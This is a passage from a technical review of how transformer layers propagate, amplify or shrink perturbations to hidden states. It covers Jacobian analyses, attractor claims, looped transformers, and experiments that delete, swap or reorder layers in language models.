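| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.005 | 0.06 | 0.66 |

The late layers are the most symmetric in every model, but the updates themselves are not symmetric at any depth. The symmetry comes from the identity, which makes up a larger share of the Jacobian in later layers. The untrained OLMo confirms this, since its late layers are already nearly symmetric. Training makes them slightly less symmetric and makes the early and middle layers strongly asymmetric.

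Late layers in Llama still alter perturbations substantially, since the size of J relative to I + J only falls from 0.96 to 0.52. If J's response is on average neither aligned with the perturbation nor opposed to it, a ratio of 0.52 means that the layer's response to random noise is about 0.6 times as long as the noise. Near-symmetry is compatible with both growth and shrinkage. A response of that length would lengthen the perturbation by 17% per layer if it pointed in an unrelated direction, and shrink it if it pointed backwards with a cosine below −0.3.

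Measured by eigenvalues, any contraction occurs in the middle of the network. In layers 5 to 19 of Llama, only 17% to 30% of the eigenvalues have a magnitude greater than one, and the eigenvalues spread outwards again in the late layers. But these middle layers are strongly non-normal, so their eigenvalues poorly predict how a perturbation changes over a few steps. About 98% of the eigenvalues come in complex pairs, which rotate a perturbation within a plane while stretching or shrinking it. This rotation is another reason to distrust any measurement that follows only the originally injected direction.

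Two simplifications limit these results. Fernando and Guitchounts ran each layer on a single token, which can attend only to itself, so their Jacobians don't capture how a perturbation shifts attention or spreads to other tokens. They also computed eigenvalues and alignments from the average Jacobian over all 1,000 passages. Averaging partly cancels responses that differ between passages, so a layer can look less reactive than it is on individual passages.

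### Funnelling is not shrinkage

Fernando and Guitchounts also multiplied the Jacobians together and asked how many directions carry most of the total stretch. Their measure, effective rank, turns the singular values σ_i into shares p_i = σ_i² / Σσ_j² and computes

exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i).

If m singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is m. For Llama it was about 436 for the last layer alone and 6.7 for the whole stack. For Gemma's 42 layers it was 5.9. In OLMo it was about 326 before training and 42 after, so training is responsible for much of the funnelling. (For most of these products the calculation kept only the 512 largest singular values, which limits the high figures but could not have produced one near seven.)

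Effective rank cannot show that a network has erased input directions, though Fernando and Guitchounts seem to suggest this when they write that only about seven of Llama's 4,096 "survive end-to-end". Effective rank depends only on the ratios between singular values, so multiplying them all by the same number leaves it unchanged, as these invented stacks show.

| Singular values of the stack | Effective rank | Random noise changes length by |
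|---|---|---|
| 1,000 in seven directions, 1 in the other 4,089 | 7.1 | 41 times |
| 0.1 in seven directions, 0.0001 in the other 4,089 | 7.1 | 0.004 times |
| 1 in all 4,096 directions | 4,096 | 1 time |

The first stack shrinks nothing at all, and the second shrinks everything. Both have the same effective rank.

A further test suggests that the trained models are more like the first. Schur decomposition rewrites any square matrix as an eigenvalue part plus a non-normal part, which in the example [[0.9, 5], [0, 0.9]] are the two 0.9s and the 5. Fernando and Guitchounts rescaled the non-normal part in every layer while keeping the eigenvalues fixed. Removing it raised Llama's effective rank from 7.1 to 45.4, and doubling it lowered the rank to 2.5. As they scaled it back in, the size of the product grew by several orders of magnitude, so the funnelling goes together with very large growth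 in a few directions. Random entries of the same total size did not reproduce the funnelling and gave an effective rank of 216, so the learned arrangement matters.

Most of the narrowing happens in the early layers, so it has little effect on a perturbation injected near the top. Quite different perturbations injected at the bottom, however, would reach the top as differences along the same few directions. This can resemble an attractor, even though none of the perturbed runs has moved back towards the clean one.

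*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025) found a similar narrowing in Llama 3.2 3B with a different kind of matrix. Golden froze every nonlinear operation at its value in the clean run, which makes the network exactly linear for that input. The matrix's stable rank, which is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest of those squares, fell steadily with depth. Stable rank, too, ignores overall size. Because the frozen operations stay fixed under a perturbation, the matrix describes how the model builds its output but does not show how it would respond to an error.

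### Two answers from one model

*Chaos in reason* includes both block Jacobians and a perturbation experiment for a 28-layer, 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The two analyses seem to give conflicting results for the last layers.

The Jacobians suggest that perturbations grow. The largest singular value of the MLP block's Jacobian is above one in every layer, and its mean-square stretch over all directions is above one in all but the first few layers. Both rise towards the end of the network. The attention block's Jacobian, measured over the whole sequence with 50 rounds of power iteration, also has a largest singular value above one in every layer.

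That attention figure grows roughly with the square root of the number of tokens. The paper attributes attention's ability to amplify perturbations to changes in where tokens attend, since averaging perturbed vectors with fixed attention weights cannot by itself enlarge them. That holds for each token's vector, but the pooled length of all the vectors can still grow. If N tokens all attend only to one perturbed token, each receives a copy of its perturbation, and the N copies together are √N times as long as one. This copying may account for some of the growth with text length.

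The perturbation experiment gave a different result. The experimenters shifted one token's input vector very slightly and tracked the resulting difference through complete layers, including normalisation and skip connections. The difference grew rapidly in the first few layers, stayed level through the middle, and shrank in the last ones. A second model, the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4-mini, showed the same qualitative pattern. The experimenters interpret the late decline as the model settling on a sharper prediction of the next token.

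This is better evidence for late contraction than a fall in relative drift, because the plot shows the absolute difference. It fits poorly with the finding by Jing and colleagues that very small perturbations keep growing in relative terms from every layer they show. The scaling exponent of 0.993 reported earlier comes from the middle layers, where the difference stays level. The difference there is almost proportional to the initial shift, as a product of Jacobians predicts, so saturation does not explain why it stops growing. Whether the decline in the last layers is equally proportional remains untested.

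The half-precision floor of about 0.0005 limits how small a shift the experiment can test. The initial shifts in the study's main runs were only 0.00025 to 0.0005 long, but they were applied at the input, where entries may be smaller and rounding finer. Rounding mostly adds differences between two runs, so it is more likely to hide a late decline than to cause one.

Normalisation probably partly explains how the MLP blocks can become more expansive just where the difference shrinks. The block Jacobians are taken with respect to the normalised state, so they leave out the normalisation step, which scales a perturbation down when the state is large. Suppose an MLP block triples any perturbation in its normalised input. If the root mean square of the state is 3, the block's response is as large as the original perturbation. If it is 30, the response is a tenth as large. A late block can therefore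 have a larger Jacobian and still have less effect on the residual stream. This doesn't explain why the difference shrank, however, because a weak response would only leave it about the same size.

A layer can shrink a perturbation only if its block's response opposes it, but the singular values of the block's Jacobian don't show sign. If a block responds to a perturbation d with −1.5d, its Jacobian stretches d by a factor of 1.5. The layer adds that response to d, which leaves −0.5d, half the original length. Strong cancellation would therefore show up as a highly expansive block, so the two findings could describe the same effect. The result also depends on the perturbation's direction. By the time a difference in the input reaches the last layers, the earlier ones have made it far from random, so neither the worst-case nor the average stretch need apply to it.

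The very last point may simply reflect the final normalisation. In the widely used Hugging Face software, the last entry in a model's list of hidden states has usually already passed through this step, which can change the length of a difference a great deal. That could not explain a decline over several layers. One could test for cancellation using only the stored states from the two runs, by subtracting the difference entering a layer from the difference leaving it and checking whether the result points against the difference that entered.

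### A report of late divergence

Li, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models*, reached the opposite conclusion about depth. They defined a quasi-Lyapunov exponent with the same form as the finite-time exponent above and applied the idea to a 40-layer Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. They report that shallow layers mostly converged, while deeper layers diverged markedly.

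The experiment is much narrower than the definition. Li and colleagues changed a single entry of one token's vector, by 0.01 or by 1% of its value, at layers 10, 20, 30 and 39. They then labelled each entry of the resulting states as divergent if it had moved by more than the original change, and as convergent otherwise. Counting these labels is not enough to determine whether the difference as a whole grew. If all 5,120 entries of a token's vector moved by a tenth of the original change, all would count as convergent, yet the difference would be about seven times as long as before. The published maps also come from one example input, "Cats are animals", so they are weak evidence for a trend with depth in either direction.

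## Displacing states and testing whether they return

Jacobians and Lyapunov exponents describe very small differences. An attractor would also have to bring back states that start far from the clean run, so some experimenters move a hidden state far from its usual value and track it through the later layers.

### What an attractor claim has to show

Suppose an experimenter moves a state to four different places, each 10 units from the clean state and in directions perpendicular to one another. Any two of the displaced states are then 14.1 units apart. The table shows how later layers might change them.

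| What the layers do | Distance from the clean run | Distance between displaced runs |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the differences on unchanged | 10 | 14.1 |
| Merge the displaced runs on a different course | 10 | 0 |
| Take every run halfway back | 5 | 7.1 |
| Return every run to the clean course | 0 | 0 |

Only the bottom row is an attractor in the full sense, so the experimenter has to measure both distances. A single displaced run would be weak evidence even if it returned completely, because the layers might happen to cancel that one direction. The size of the region matters too. To find it, the experimenter has to increase the displacement in each direction until the runs stop returning. (Interpolation finds edges of this sort between plateaus, but states on a plateau need not draw together.)

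The test needs two controls. Repeating it on an untrained network with the same architecture would show how much of the return comes from the architecture alone. The second control needs no other model. It adds the clean run's layer updates to the displaced state, which gives the path the state would take if the layers did not respond to the displacement. Any apparent return along that path comes from the added updates diluting the displacement.

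Finally, each run has to return to the course for its own text, not to one shared by every prompt.

### Moving Llama's states around a plane

Fernando and Guitchounts tried large displacements in Llama 3.1 8B. They recorded the last token's state before every attention and MLP block for 1,000 short passages, which gave 64 states per passage. They then used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the two directions in which these states varied most, and laid out a grid, typically of 10 by 10 points, on the plane spanned by those directions. For one fixed prompt, they moved the state to each grid point in turn at layer 0, 7, 15, 23 or 31 and ran the remaining layers.

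Fernando and Guitchounts describe their results differently in their paper and their later conference abstract. In the abstract, they report the pull towards the original position only in the early layers.

| Layer of displacement | Paper | Conference abstract |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Highly variable, often ending far from the usual path | Pull towards the original position |
| 7 | More robust recovery | Pull towards the original position |
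| 15 and 23 | More robust recovery | Systematic movement, but not towards the original position |
| 31 | Even further from the usual path than after layer 0 | Not described separately |

Timing may explain some of the disagreement. The arrows in their plots summarise only the next 12 blocks, or six layers, so a state displaced at layer 0 could first move back and still end far away. The displaced runs had not rejoined the normal path by the end of the model. Layer 31 is the last layer, counting from 0, so a state displaced there has almost no time to return. Layer 23 is therefore the only one of the five tested layers that is in the last third of the model and still has several layers after it. It is also one of the layers on which the two accounts disagree.

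### What two dimensions leave unseen

The converging arrows suggest that the layers respond to the displacement in some way. Neutral layers would add the same update to every displaced state, so the arrows would be parallel. But a displacement can leave the plane without disappearing. Suppose a displacement of length 50 lies entirely in the plane, and later layers rotate it into a random direction without shortening it. Llama's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so on average only 2/4,096 of the squared length stays in the plane. The displacement visible in the plane drops to about 1.1, which looks like a 98% return, although the full distance from the clean run is still 50.

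The displacement method causes a further problem. To convert a grid point into a full state, Fernando and Guitchounts set the other 4,094 components to their average over all passages and all depths. This erases nearly everything that distinguishes the prompt, even when the grid point matches the clean state in the remaining two dimensions. The 100 starting states also differ only in those two dimensions. Because residual stream vectors get longer with depth, the average mostly reflects late layers, and a state built from it is probably far too long for layer 0. That might be why runs displaced at layer 0 ended so far away.

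An extra run could separate these effects by keeping the state's own position in the plane while still resetting everything else. Any later deviation would then come from the reset alone. Fernando and Guitchounts acknowledge that their displacements may not represent subtler changes, and they leave open whether the behaviour comes from training or the architecture.

*Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (2026) uses a stricter return test on models that solve puzzles by repeatedly updating a hidden state. It plots trajectories in two dimensions but checks for a return using the full state, in 32-bit arithmetic, and separately estimates whether nearby states converge. In one puzzle, the state repeated every three steps but failed the convergence test, so an apparently exact return did not establish an attractor.

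### Directions that settle in a vision transformer

Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025) make a more detailed case for attractors in *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in Vision Transformers*, using an approach they call "Dynamical Interpretability". They mainly study DINOv2-Giant, a vision transformer that turns images into general-purpose features. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. DINOv2-Giant adds a class token, which gathers information about the whole image, and four register tokens, which provide spare working space.

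Because the state vectors of every kind of token grow steadily longer with depth, Jacobs and colleagues rule out convergence in distance and study only direction. They report that the cosine between a token's state at each layer and its final state follows an S-shaped curve and levels off near one. Some rise is inevitable, since the cosine of the final state with itself is one. Even if every layer added an equally long update perpendicular to the current state, the cosine would be 0.71 halfway through the layers and 0.95 after 90% of them. The reported curve levels off more than this baseline does, which means that late layers turn the state very little. It does not show that a state that started in a different direction would end up in the same place.

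Images from the same class start in different states and end up in compact, neighbouring regions. However, DINOv2's training rewards similar outputs for different crops of one image, and the model is meant to group related images. A model can learn to group inputs without learning to correct errors in its own hidden states.

To test for repair, Jacobs and colleagues added small Gaussian noise at one layer and found that the average perturbed path moved back towards the clean one. Dilution would also produce this result, because token states grow with depth.

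A second measurement is more informative because dilution cannot distort it. Jacobs and colleagues injected noise of the same absolute size at different layers and compared the final changes in direction. If the layers neither amplified nor reduced the noise, the injection layer would make no difference. For patch tokens, the main text describes a final change that gets smaller as the injection moves deeper. Noise that passed through more layers therefore caused a larger final change, which means growth, although they interpret it as attenuation. The figure's caption instead describes a change that gets smaller as more layers remain after the injection, which would mean attenuation. For the class token, sensitivity rises when the injection comes late. They attribute this to information accumulating near the output, but it could also mean that the layers partly remove earlier noise.

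The falling rank in late layers shows that tokens move together, but it is weaker evidence for repair than it may appear. Across tokens, the changes in direction from one layer to the next come to occupy only about six effective dimensions. The noise spreads over all 1,536 dimensions of the stream, so if the perturbed run's updates stayed within the same six or so directions, they could remove only about 0.4% of the noise's squared length.

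Jacobs and colleagues also fitted one linear map to the average path through all the layers. Its eigenvalues lay just inside the unit circle, close to one, which they describe as near-neutral movement with weak contraction. But they had first rescaled every state to length one, which their appendix gives as the reason the eigenvalues stay inside the circle. They also fitted the map to clean paths, so it describes where those paths go, which can differ from what happens to a displaced state.

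### Do the results carry over to language models?

The slowdown in direction does seem to carry over to Llama 3.1 8B, where Fernando and Guitchounts found that states at successive layers became more similar in direction with depth. But the distance between successive states increased, most steeply in the last third of the model. Llama's late states therefore settle only in direction, which is the sense Jacobs and colleagues use.

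The evidence for self-correction in DINOv2 applies less well to language models. A language model predicts the next word from the last token. The nearest counterpart in DINOv2 is the class token, not an image patch, and the class token turns sharply in the late layers, while patches and registers account for much of the steadier behaviour. Language models must also distinguish prompts that differ by a single word, so the grouping of similar images is a poor guide to how strongly language model states should converge.

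The block-recurrent hypothesis in the paper's title offers a different link, because if a stack repeats one rule for several layers, that rule could have a fixed point. Jacobs and colleagues trained substitutes for a smaller, 12-layer DINOv2 that reuse a few blocks and reproduce its hidden states at every layer. With two blocks, one applied seven times and the other five, the substitute recovered 96% of the original's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-classification test. However, their substitutes reproduced the hidden states of untrained vision transformers even better than those of trained ones, so the repetition comes at least partly from the architecture. Giving each block the layer number improved accuracy, from 72.7% to 75.2% in one comparison, which suggests that the rule changes somewhat from layer to layer.

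### Looped models that reach fixed points

A looped transformer applies exactly the same layers on every pass, so an experimenter can add more passes to find out whether the state settles. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* examined four such models on 256 maths problems, using the state after 128 passes as an approximate fixed point. By plain distance in the full space, Huginn, Parcae and a looped version of Llama approached that state quickly, while Ouro, with 1.4 billion parameters, kept drifting. Each layer in the block had its own fixed point, so even after convergence the state moved through the same cycle on every pass. This cycle is the closest looped equivalent of the clean path in an ordinary stack.

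Huginn also meets the requirement for several starting states. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), the paper that introduced it, found similar trajectories from different random starts. Many tokens converged to a point, while others followed orbits or drifted steadily in one direction, and the type of movement did not depend on the start. However, Huginn is trained from random starting states, which directly encourages this independence, whereas ordinary language models are not trained on displaced states.

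The untrained controls in *A Mechanistic Analysis* differed mainly in whether they used input injection, in which the model feeds the original input back into the block on every pass. Most of the randomly initialised designs with injection reached stable fixed points, but none of those without it did. One pre-norm design without injection still had a high cosine similarity to its supposed fixed point, because its state vector had grown so long that new updates barely changed its direction. The paper calls this an "illusion of convergence". Ordinary language models also typically use pre-norm without input injection, so measuring only the direction of their states can mislead in the same way.

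A simple equation explains why injection matters so much. If e is the input and x(t) the state after t passes, then

x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·e + R,

where A and B are matrices and R stands for the nonlinear part. Without injection, A is the identity. An old perturbation therefore stays at full size unless R cancels it, exactly as in an ordinary residual stream. In three pretrained models that researchers had converted into looped ones, the largest eigenvalue of A had a magnitude of 0.45 to 0.52. At 0.5, and leaving aside R and any temporary non-normal growth, half of a difference would disappear on each pass and only 0.4% would remain after eight. These models discard old states by design.

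Looped models can converge in every direction without losing the text because they receive the input again on every pass. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) shows that a loop without this injection becomes exponentially less sensitive to its starting state as it converges to a stable fixed point. The starting state holds the only copy of the text, so the loop loses the text too. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) found that a concept Huginn had computed by the second or third pass stayed readable through all sixteen, but that the re-injected input sustained it, not the recurrent state. An ordinary transformer receives its input only once, at the first layer, so late layers that converged in every direction, as Huginn's passes do, would erase the text along with the error.

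A transformer with shared weights may not converge, and input injection does not guarantee useful convergence. *Dynamical phase selection controls compute scaling in looped transformers* (2026) found that trained loops could settle or keep oscillating depending on their initial weights. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes models whose performance peaks at some number of passes and then collapses. To address this, the paper adds a training penalty on the largest eigenvalues of the loop's Jacobian. It also reports a trade-off between stability and effectiveness in existing designs.

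### Large effects that nearly cancel

*Lyapunov Spectral Analysis of Loop Transformer Dynamics* measured how fast small differences between states grow or shrink in Huginn and Ouro, in every direction rather than only the fastest-growing one. In Huginn, they shrink in every direction. This can be consistent with Huginn's occasional orbits, because neighbouring states can converge onto the same orbit. Ouro is mildly chaotic, so at least some small differences grow from pass to pass, which fits its failure to reach a fixed point. Across eight training checkpoints, Huginn's convergence appeared early and persisted.

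In both models, some parts of the loop strongly compress differences between states, and other parts expand them by nearly as much. For example, if one part shrinks a difference twentyfold and the next enlarges it eighteenfold, the difference shrinks by only 10% over the full pass. Measuring either part alone would therefore give a very misleading picture of the loop. In Ouro, the compression and expansion that offset each other are spread over 25 sublayers, while in Huginn they occur almost entirely in the component that mixes in the input and the first block after it.

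Ordinary stacks could contain a similar balance. If their late layers compressed differences that earlier layers had expanded, a difference introduced at the bottom could reach the top at about its original size, while one injected just before the compression would shrink a great deal. We could then learn little about errors from the early layers by observing that the stack absorbs noise injected late.

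### Noise in a rectified loop

A standard loop uses each pass's output as the next pass's input. In *Rectified Looped Transformer*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replace this with a weighted average of the current input and the new output. With K passes, the output's weight starts at 1/K and rises to one on the last pass. They trained both versions with three shared layers and eight passes.

Their theory bounds how much an initial perturbation can grow. If a single pass can enlarge a difference by at most 1.5 times, eight passes can enlarge it by at most 25.6 times in the standard loop and 3.3 times in the rectified loop. Both bounds exceed one, so neither implies contraction.

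Adding noise to the first input moved the final output less in the rectified model at every noise level tested. This comparison uses absolute distance, which may exaggerate the difference in stability. Between the first and eighth passes, the standard model's state grew to 5.08 times its length, while the rectified model's shrank to 0.65 times. If the two states were equally long after the first pass, the same relative drift would be nearly eight times as large in absolute terms in the standard model.

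They also added noise on every pass and measured the loss in prediction quality, which avoids this problem. With noise at half the scale of the block's output, cross-entropy rose by 0.61 nats per token in the rectified model and 2.86 in the standard one, multiplying perplexity by about 1.8 and 17 respectively. Much of the rectified model's advantage comes directly from the averaging rule, which multiplies the output noise by a small weight early in the loop. The advantage was smaller when the noise was added after the averaging.

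Both models predicted worse when run beyond their trained depth of eight passes, and the standard loop worsened much more than the rectified one. With eight passes, perplexity on the Pile, a large text collection, was 11.08 for the standard loop and 10.82 for the rectified one. With 32 passes, it was 57.72 and 17.72. In one example, the standard model's state had a first principal coordinate of 62.5 after eight passes and 388.3 after 24. The model predicted well at eight passes while its state was still moving, so good output at the trained depth does not imply that a state has settled. The rectified model's endpoints stayed closer together, but its rule also takes smaller steps when more passes are available, so their closeness does not prove that there is an attractor.

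### What extra passes make possible

This last kind of test is impossible in an ordinary stack, which has a fixed number of layers. Suppose one process shrinks a difference by 2% per step forever, while another halves it over 32 steps and then stops. After 32 steps, 52% of the difference remains in the first case and 50% in the second, too close for any realistic measurement of the final size to distinguish. After 128 steps, the figures are 8% and 50%. A looped model can run for those extra steps. Farid had only six or twelve layers to estimate growth rates from in the Pythia models, and even a 32-layer model ends just where the two processes begin to diverge.

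Repeating an ordinary model's last layers would not overcome this limit, because it would create a new network that was never trained with the extra steps. Testing that network for a fixed point would not show whether the original layers return a displaced state to the clean path before the output.

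## Deleting, swapping and reordering layers

Experimenters can also disturb an ordinary model by removing or reordering its layers. Many models still make most of the same next-token predictions after losing a layer, which researchers often take as a sign that the layers are redundant. The amount of redundancy they find depends heavily on the task they use to test the altered model.

### What each intervention changes

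To skip a layer, the experimenter passes its input on unchanged, so that h(l+1) = h(l). This is equivalent to adding a perturbation of −f(h) just after the layer, where f(h) is the layer's own update, so the experimenter can't choose the perturbation's size or direction. The remaining layers respond to it as they would to any other perturbation.

Removing a contiguous block skips several layers in a row. Swapping neighbours runs layer l+1 before layer l, and shuffling changes the order of many layers at once. Running layers in parallel gives them all the same input and combines what they add to the residual stream.

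We can compare these interventions using just two layers, with updates f₁ and f₂. If the updates are small, the second layer's update in the intact model is about f₂(h) + J₂f₁(h), where J₂ is the Jacobian of f₂. The last column below uses this approximation.

| Intervention | State after both layers | Difference from the intact model |
|---|---|---|
| None | h + f₁(h) + f₂(h + f₁(h)) | 0 |
| Skip layer 1 | h + f₂(h) | −f₁ − J₂f₁ |
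| Run both in parallel, add the updates | h + f₁(h) + f₂(h) | −J₂f₁ |
| Exchange the layers | h + f₂(h) + f₁(h + f₂(h)) | J₁f₂ − J₂f₁ |

Suppose both layers' updates have length 1, each layer's response to the other's update has length 0.3, and all these vectors are perpendicular. Skipping layer 1 then changes the state by 1.04, swapping the layers changes it by 0.42, and running them in parallel changes it by 0.30. Swapping keeps both updates and changes only each layer's input, so it will usually do less harm than skipping a layer.

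Some researchers test the altered model immediately, and others finetune it first. Finetuning changes the remaining layers, so a good score afterwards shows what a shorter model can learn but is weak evidence of how the original layers respond to a missing update.

### From image networks to transformers

In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016), Veit, Wilber and Belongie deleted layers from image classifiers that also compute h + f(h). Their main network had 54 blocks and sorted small photographs into ten classes. Deleting any one block barely changed its error, except at the blocks that reduce the image's resolution, where error rose modestly. When they deleted any one layer from a control, a 15-layer VGG-type network without skip connections, its accuracy fell to chance.

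They also deleted random sets of blocks, and the error was only about 20% with ten blocks gone. As they swapped more random pairs of blocks, the error rose smoothly.

Veit and colleagues explain this by rewriting the network as a collection of paths, where each block is either used or skipped. A network with 54 blocks has 2⁵⁴ paths, and deleting one block removes half of them. They compare the paths to an ensemble, a group of models whose combined prediction changes little when some are removed. A reviewer for NeurIPS, which accepted the paper, objected that the rewriting is exact only if the blocks are linear. Otherwise f₂(h + f₁(h)) does not split into f₂(h) and f₂(f₁(h)). The number of paths is also a poor guide to performance, because deleting ten blocks removes 99.9% of them and the network still classifies about four images in five correctly.

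Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) applied the same test to a transformer in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. They skipped each of the 32 layers of Pythia 6.9B in turn and measured prediction loss on the Pile. Only the first layer was crucial, and skipping any other layer barely raised the loss.

Skipping a layer may also do damage that has little to do with the information it computes. If a layer adds roughly the same vector to every state, later layers may have come to depend on that vector. Belrose and colleagues used average values instead of zeros for this kind of reason when they erased single directions from hidden states. *Ghosted Layers* (Yun, Jo and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem in pruned models by inserting a linear map at the cut to reconstruct the difference the missing layers would have made. The map is computed from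 a small set of texts without any training.

### Which layers matter in language models

*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) is the broadest study of single deletions and swaps. It covers 16 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The main deletion and swap results come from the four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, run on a million tokens of the Pile without retraining. For each altered model, the researchers recorded the KL divergence from the intact model's output and how often both models ranked the same token first.

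The altered models kept 72% to 95% of the original top-token accuracy. That range must exclude the first layer, because deleting or moving it was catastrophic in every model and spread the predictions over many tokens. Lad and colleagues regard the first layer as an extension of the token embedding, which would make removing it very different from losing one update among many.

The effect of exchanging the last two layers varied by model. In some models it was about as destructive as moving the first layer, while GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions. In the middle of the stack, exchanging layers did less harm than deleting them. Lad and colleagues take this as a hint that some layers' operations commute, meaning that their order doesn't matter. By the approximation above, a weak response from each layer to its neighbour's output is enough to produce this result.

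From these results and several other measurements, they propose four overlapping stages of computation.

| Stage | Position | Proposed function | Supporting evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | First layers | Join word pieces into words and names | Attention goes mostly to nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Up to about the middle | Build up features of meaning | Word sense is easiest to decode mid-stack, but next-token predictions are still vague |
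| Prediction ensembling | From about the middle | Turn features into candidate next tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens become common and predictions narrow |
| Residual sharpening | Last few layers | Remove features and tokens that no longer fit | Neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them, and MLP outputs are longest |

The version that NeurIPS published, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, calls the last stage "residual calibration".

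The suppressing neurons, like the neurons that clear space in the residual stream, are active in ordinary runs, so finding them in the late layers does not show that those layers repair injected errors.

Lad and colleagues also ran each layer in a block of five twice in a row (5-5-6-6-7-7 and so on). Repeating layers in the second half of the model made its predictions more confident, and repeating those at 80% to 90% of its depth improved benchmark scores. If these layers had already brought the state to a stable point, running them again should have changed little.

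In Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL, most blocks kept writing much the same vector after being swapped with another layer. In the first half of the stack, an MLP block's output overlapped most with that of the layer it had replaced. In the second half, the output stayed close to the block's usual output and was nearly perpendicular to the replaced layer's. The late MLP blocks are therefore not copies of one another, even though many of them can be removed without changing the top prediction.

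### Rules for choosing what to cut

Two methods from March 2024 turned this tolerance into a way of making models smaller. One is by Men, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *ShortGPT*, the published version of that work. They score each layer by its Block Influence,

BI(l) = 1 − average cosine between h(l) and h(l+1),

which is the cosine distance between the layer's input and output. They compute it on a set of books and delete the layers with the lowest scores.

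Removing 10 of the 40 layers of Llama2-13B in this way hardly affected its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Accuracy fell from 55.0% to 54.7% according to the paper's results table, or to 52.2% according to its introduction. Average accuracy over eleven benchmarks fell from 58.5% to 53.6%, so Men and colleagues report that the model kept 92% of its performance.

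That percentage overstates how much ability the pruned model kept, because guessing earns points. On PIQA, which offers two answers per question, the pruned model scored 73.5% and the original scored 79.7%. The pruned score is 92% of the original score, but its margin over chance is only 79% of the original's. On CMNLI, a Chinese test with three possible answers, both models scored 33%, which is chance, so the full model had no ability there for pruning to reduce.

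Block Influence uses cosine similarity, so it doesn't measure changes in the state's length. A layer that only doubled the state's length would score zero, but removing it would make later updates of the usual size change the state's direction about twice as much. Block Influence still worked better than the simpler rules Men and colleagues tried, though ranking layers by the length of their update relative to their output came close.

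The last layer was again an exception. Deleting it from Llama2-7B raised perplexity from 7.60 to 13.37. Deleting only its MLP block raised perplexity to 12.35, and deleting only its attention block raised it to 7.65. Men and colleagues suggest that the final MLP block functions as part of the readout.

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, score a whole block at once. To remove n layers, they compute the angular distance

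d = (1/π) · arccos( cosine between h(l) and h(l+n) )

for every possible starting layer l, and cut where d is smallest. The two rules can disagree. Suppose the state is (10, 0), one layer adds (0, 10) and the next adds (0, −10). Each layer has a Block Influence of 0.29, which would probably protect both of them, but the angular distance across the pair is zero.

After removing layers, Gromov and colleagues "heal" the model by briefly finetuning a small set of added weights. This step fits on a single GPU, according to a summary by IAIFI, an institute for AI and physics. Llama-2-70B's question-answering accuracy held until about 40% of its 80 layers were gone, then dropped abruptly. The distances were smallest among the deeper layers, except in blocks that included the last layer. Zyphra, a company where one of the researchers works, concludes that the last layer should never be removed.

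These large cuts test late-layer correction less directly than deleting a single layer near the middle, because they can remove most of the late layers thought to correct errors. If a model still answers well after such a cut, it didn't need those layers for the questions tested, but this isn't evidence for or against their ability to correct an error.

### Shuffled, parallel and repeated layers

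In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) changed how the middle layers of Llama2 and BERT models were run, leaving the first and last few layers in place. They skipped the middle layers, reversed them, put them in random order, or ran them all on the same input and averaged the outputs. Performance on standard benchmarks usually fell gradually as they altered more layers. Random order did less harm than reversed order, and changing the order hurt performance more on tasks involving mathematics or reasoning than on other language tasks.

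Their most telling test replaced all the middle layers with copies of the one at the centre. This did more damage than any other change they tried, including skipping the middle layers altogether, which suggests that the layers are not interchangeable. It appears that the middle layers can process one another's states, which is why shuffling works at all, but perform different computations on them.

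Averaging also shrinks the parallel layers' contribution. The average of ten outputs h + f(h) is h plus a tenth of the summed updates, so the state moves only a tenth as far as it would if the updates were added. Sun, Pickett and colleagues got better results when they fed the average back through the same layers several times. The best number of repeats grew roughly in proportion to the number of parallel layers, as one would expect if the repeats were making up for the smaller update.

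### Long reasoning fails first

*ShortGPT* already showed that pruning can badly hurt performance on tasks that require the model to write out an answer. The same pruned Llama2-13B that kept its MMLU score fell from 28.9% to 2.4% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

Men and colleagues nearly eliminated this loss by skipping the ten layers only for prompt tokens and running generated tokens through all 40. GSM8K accuracy recovered to 26.9%. The full stack could therefore work from prompt states that lacked ten layers of updates, even though this considerable disturbance reached the new tokens through attention. They infer that the original collapse came from errors accumulating during generation. But the scheme also restores all the layers that generated tokens need for the calculation itself, so it doesn't separate the two explanations.

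In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to models that write thousands of tokens of reasoning before answering. They removed layers from the 36-layer Qwen3-8B, using Block Influence to choose which ones. MMLU accuracy declined slowly with each deletion, but accuracy on AIME24, a set of 30 competition maths problems, collapsed after one deletion and was close to zero once a tenth of the layers had been removed.

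Their more detailed experiments put the threshold slightly later. They gave the models between 512 and 8,192 tokens for reasoning and checked whether accuracy rose with the allowance. With one layer missing, Qwen3-8B still benefited from more reasoning, and on one science benchmark it matched or slightly beat the intact model at some settings. With two or three layers missing, the benefit disappeared. s1.1-7B was more fragile, and losing a single layer hurt its performance substantially. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so the score of a model that solves 60% on average would vary by about nine points from run to run. Small differences on that benchmark therefore mean little, but a fall to nearly zero is far outside that range.

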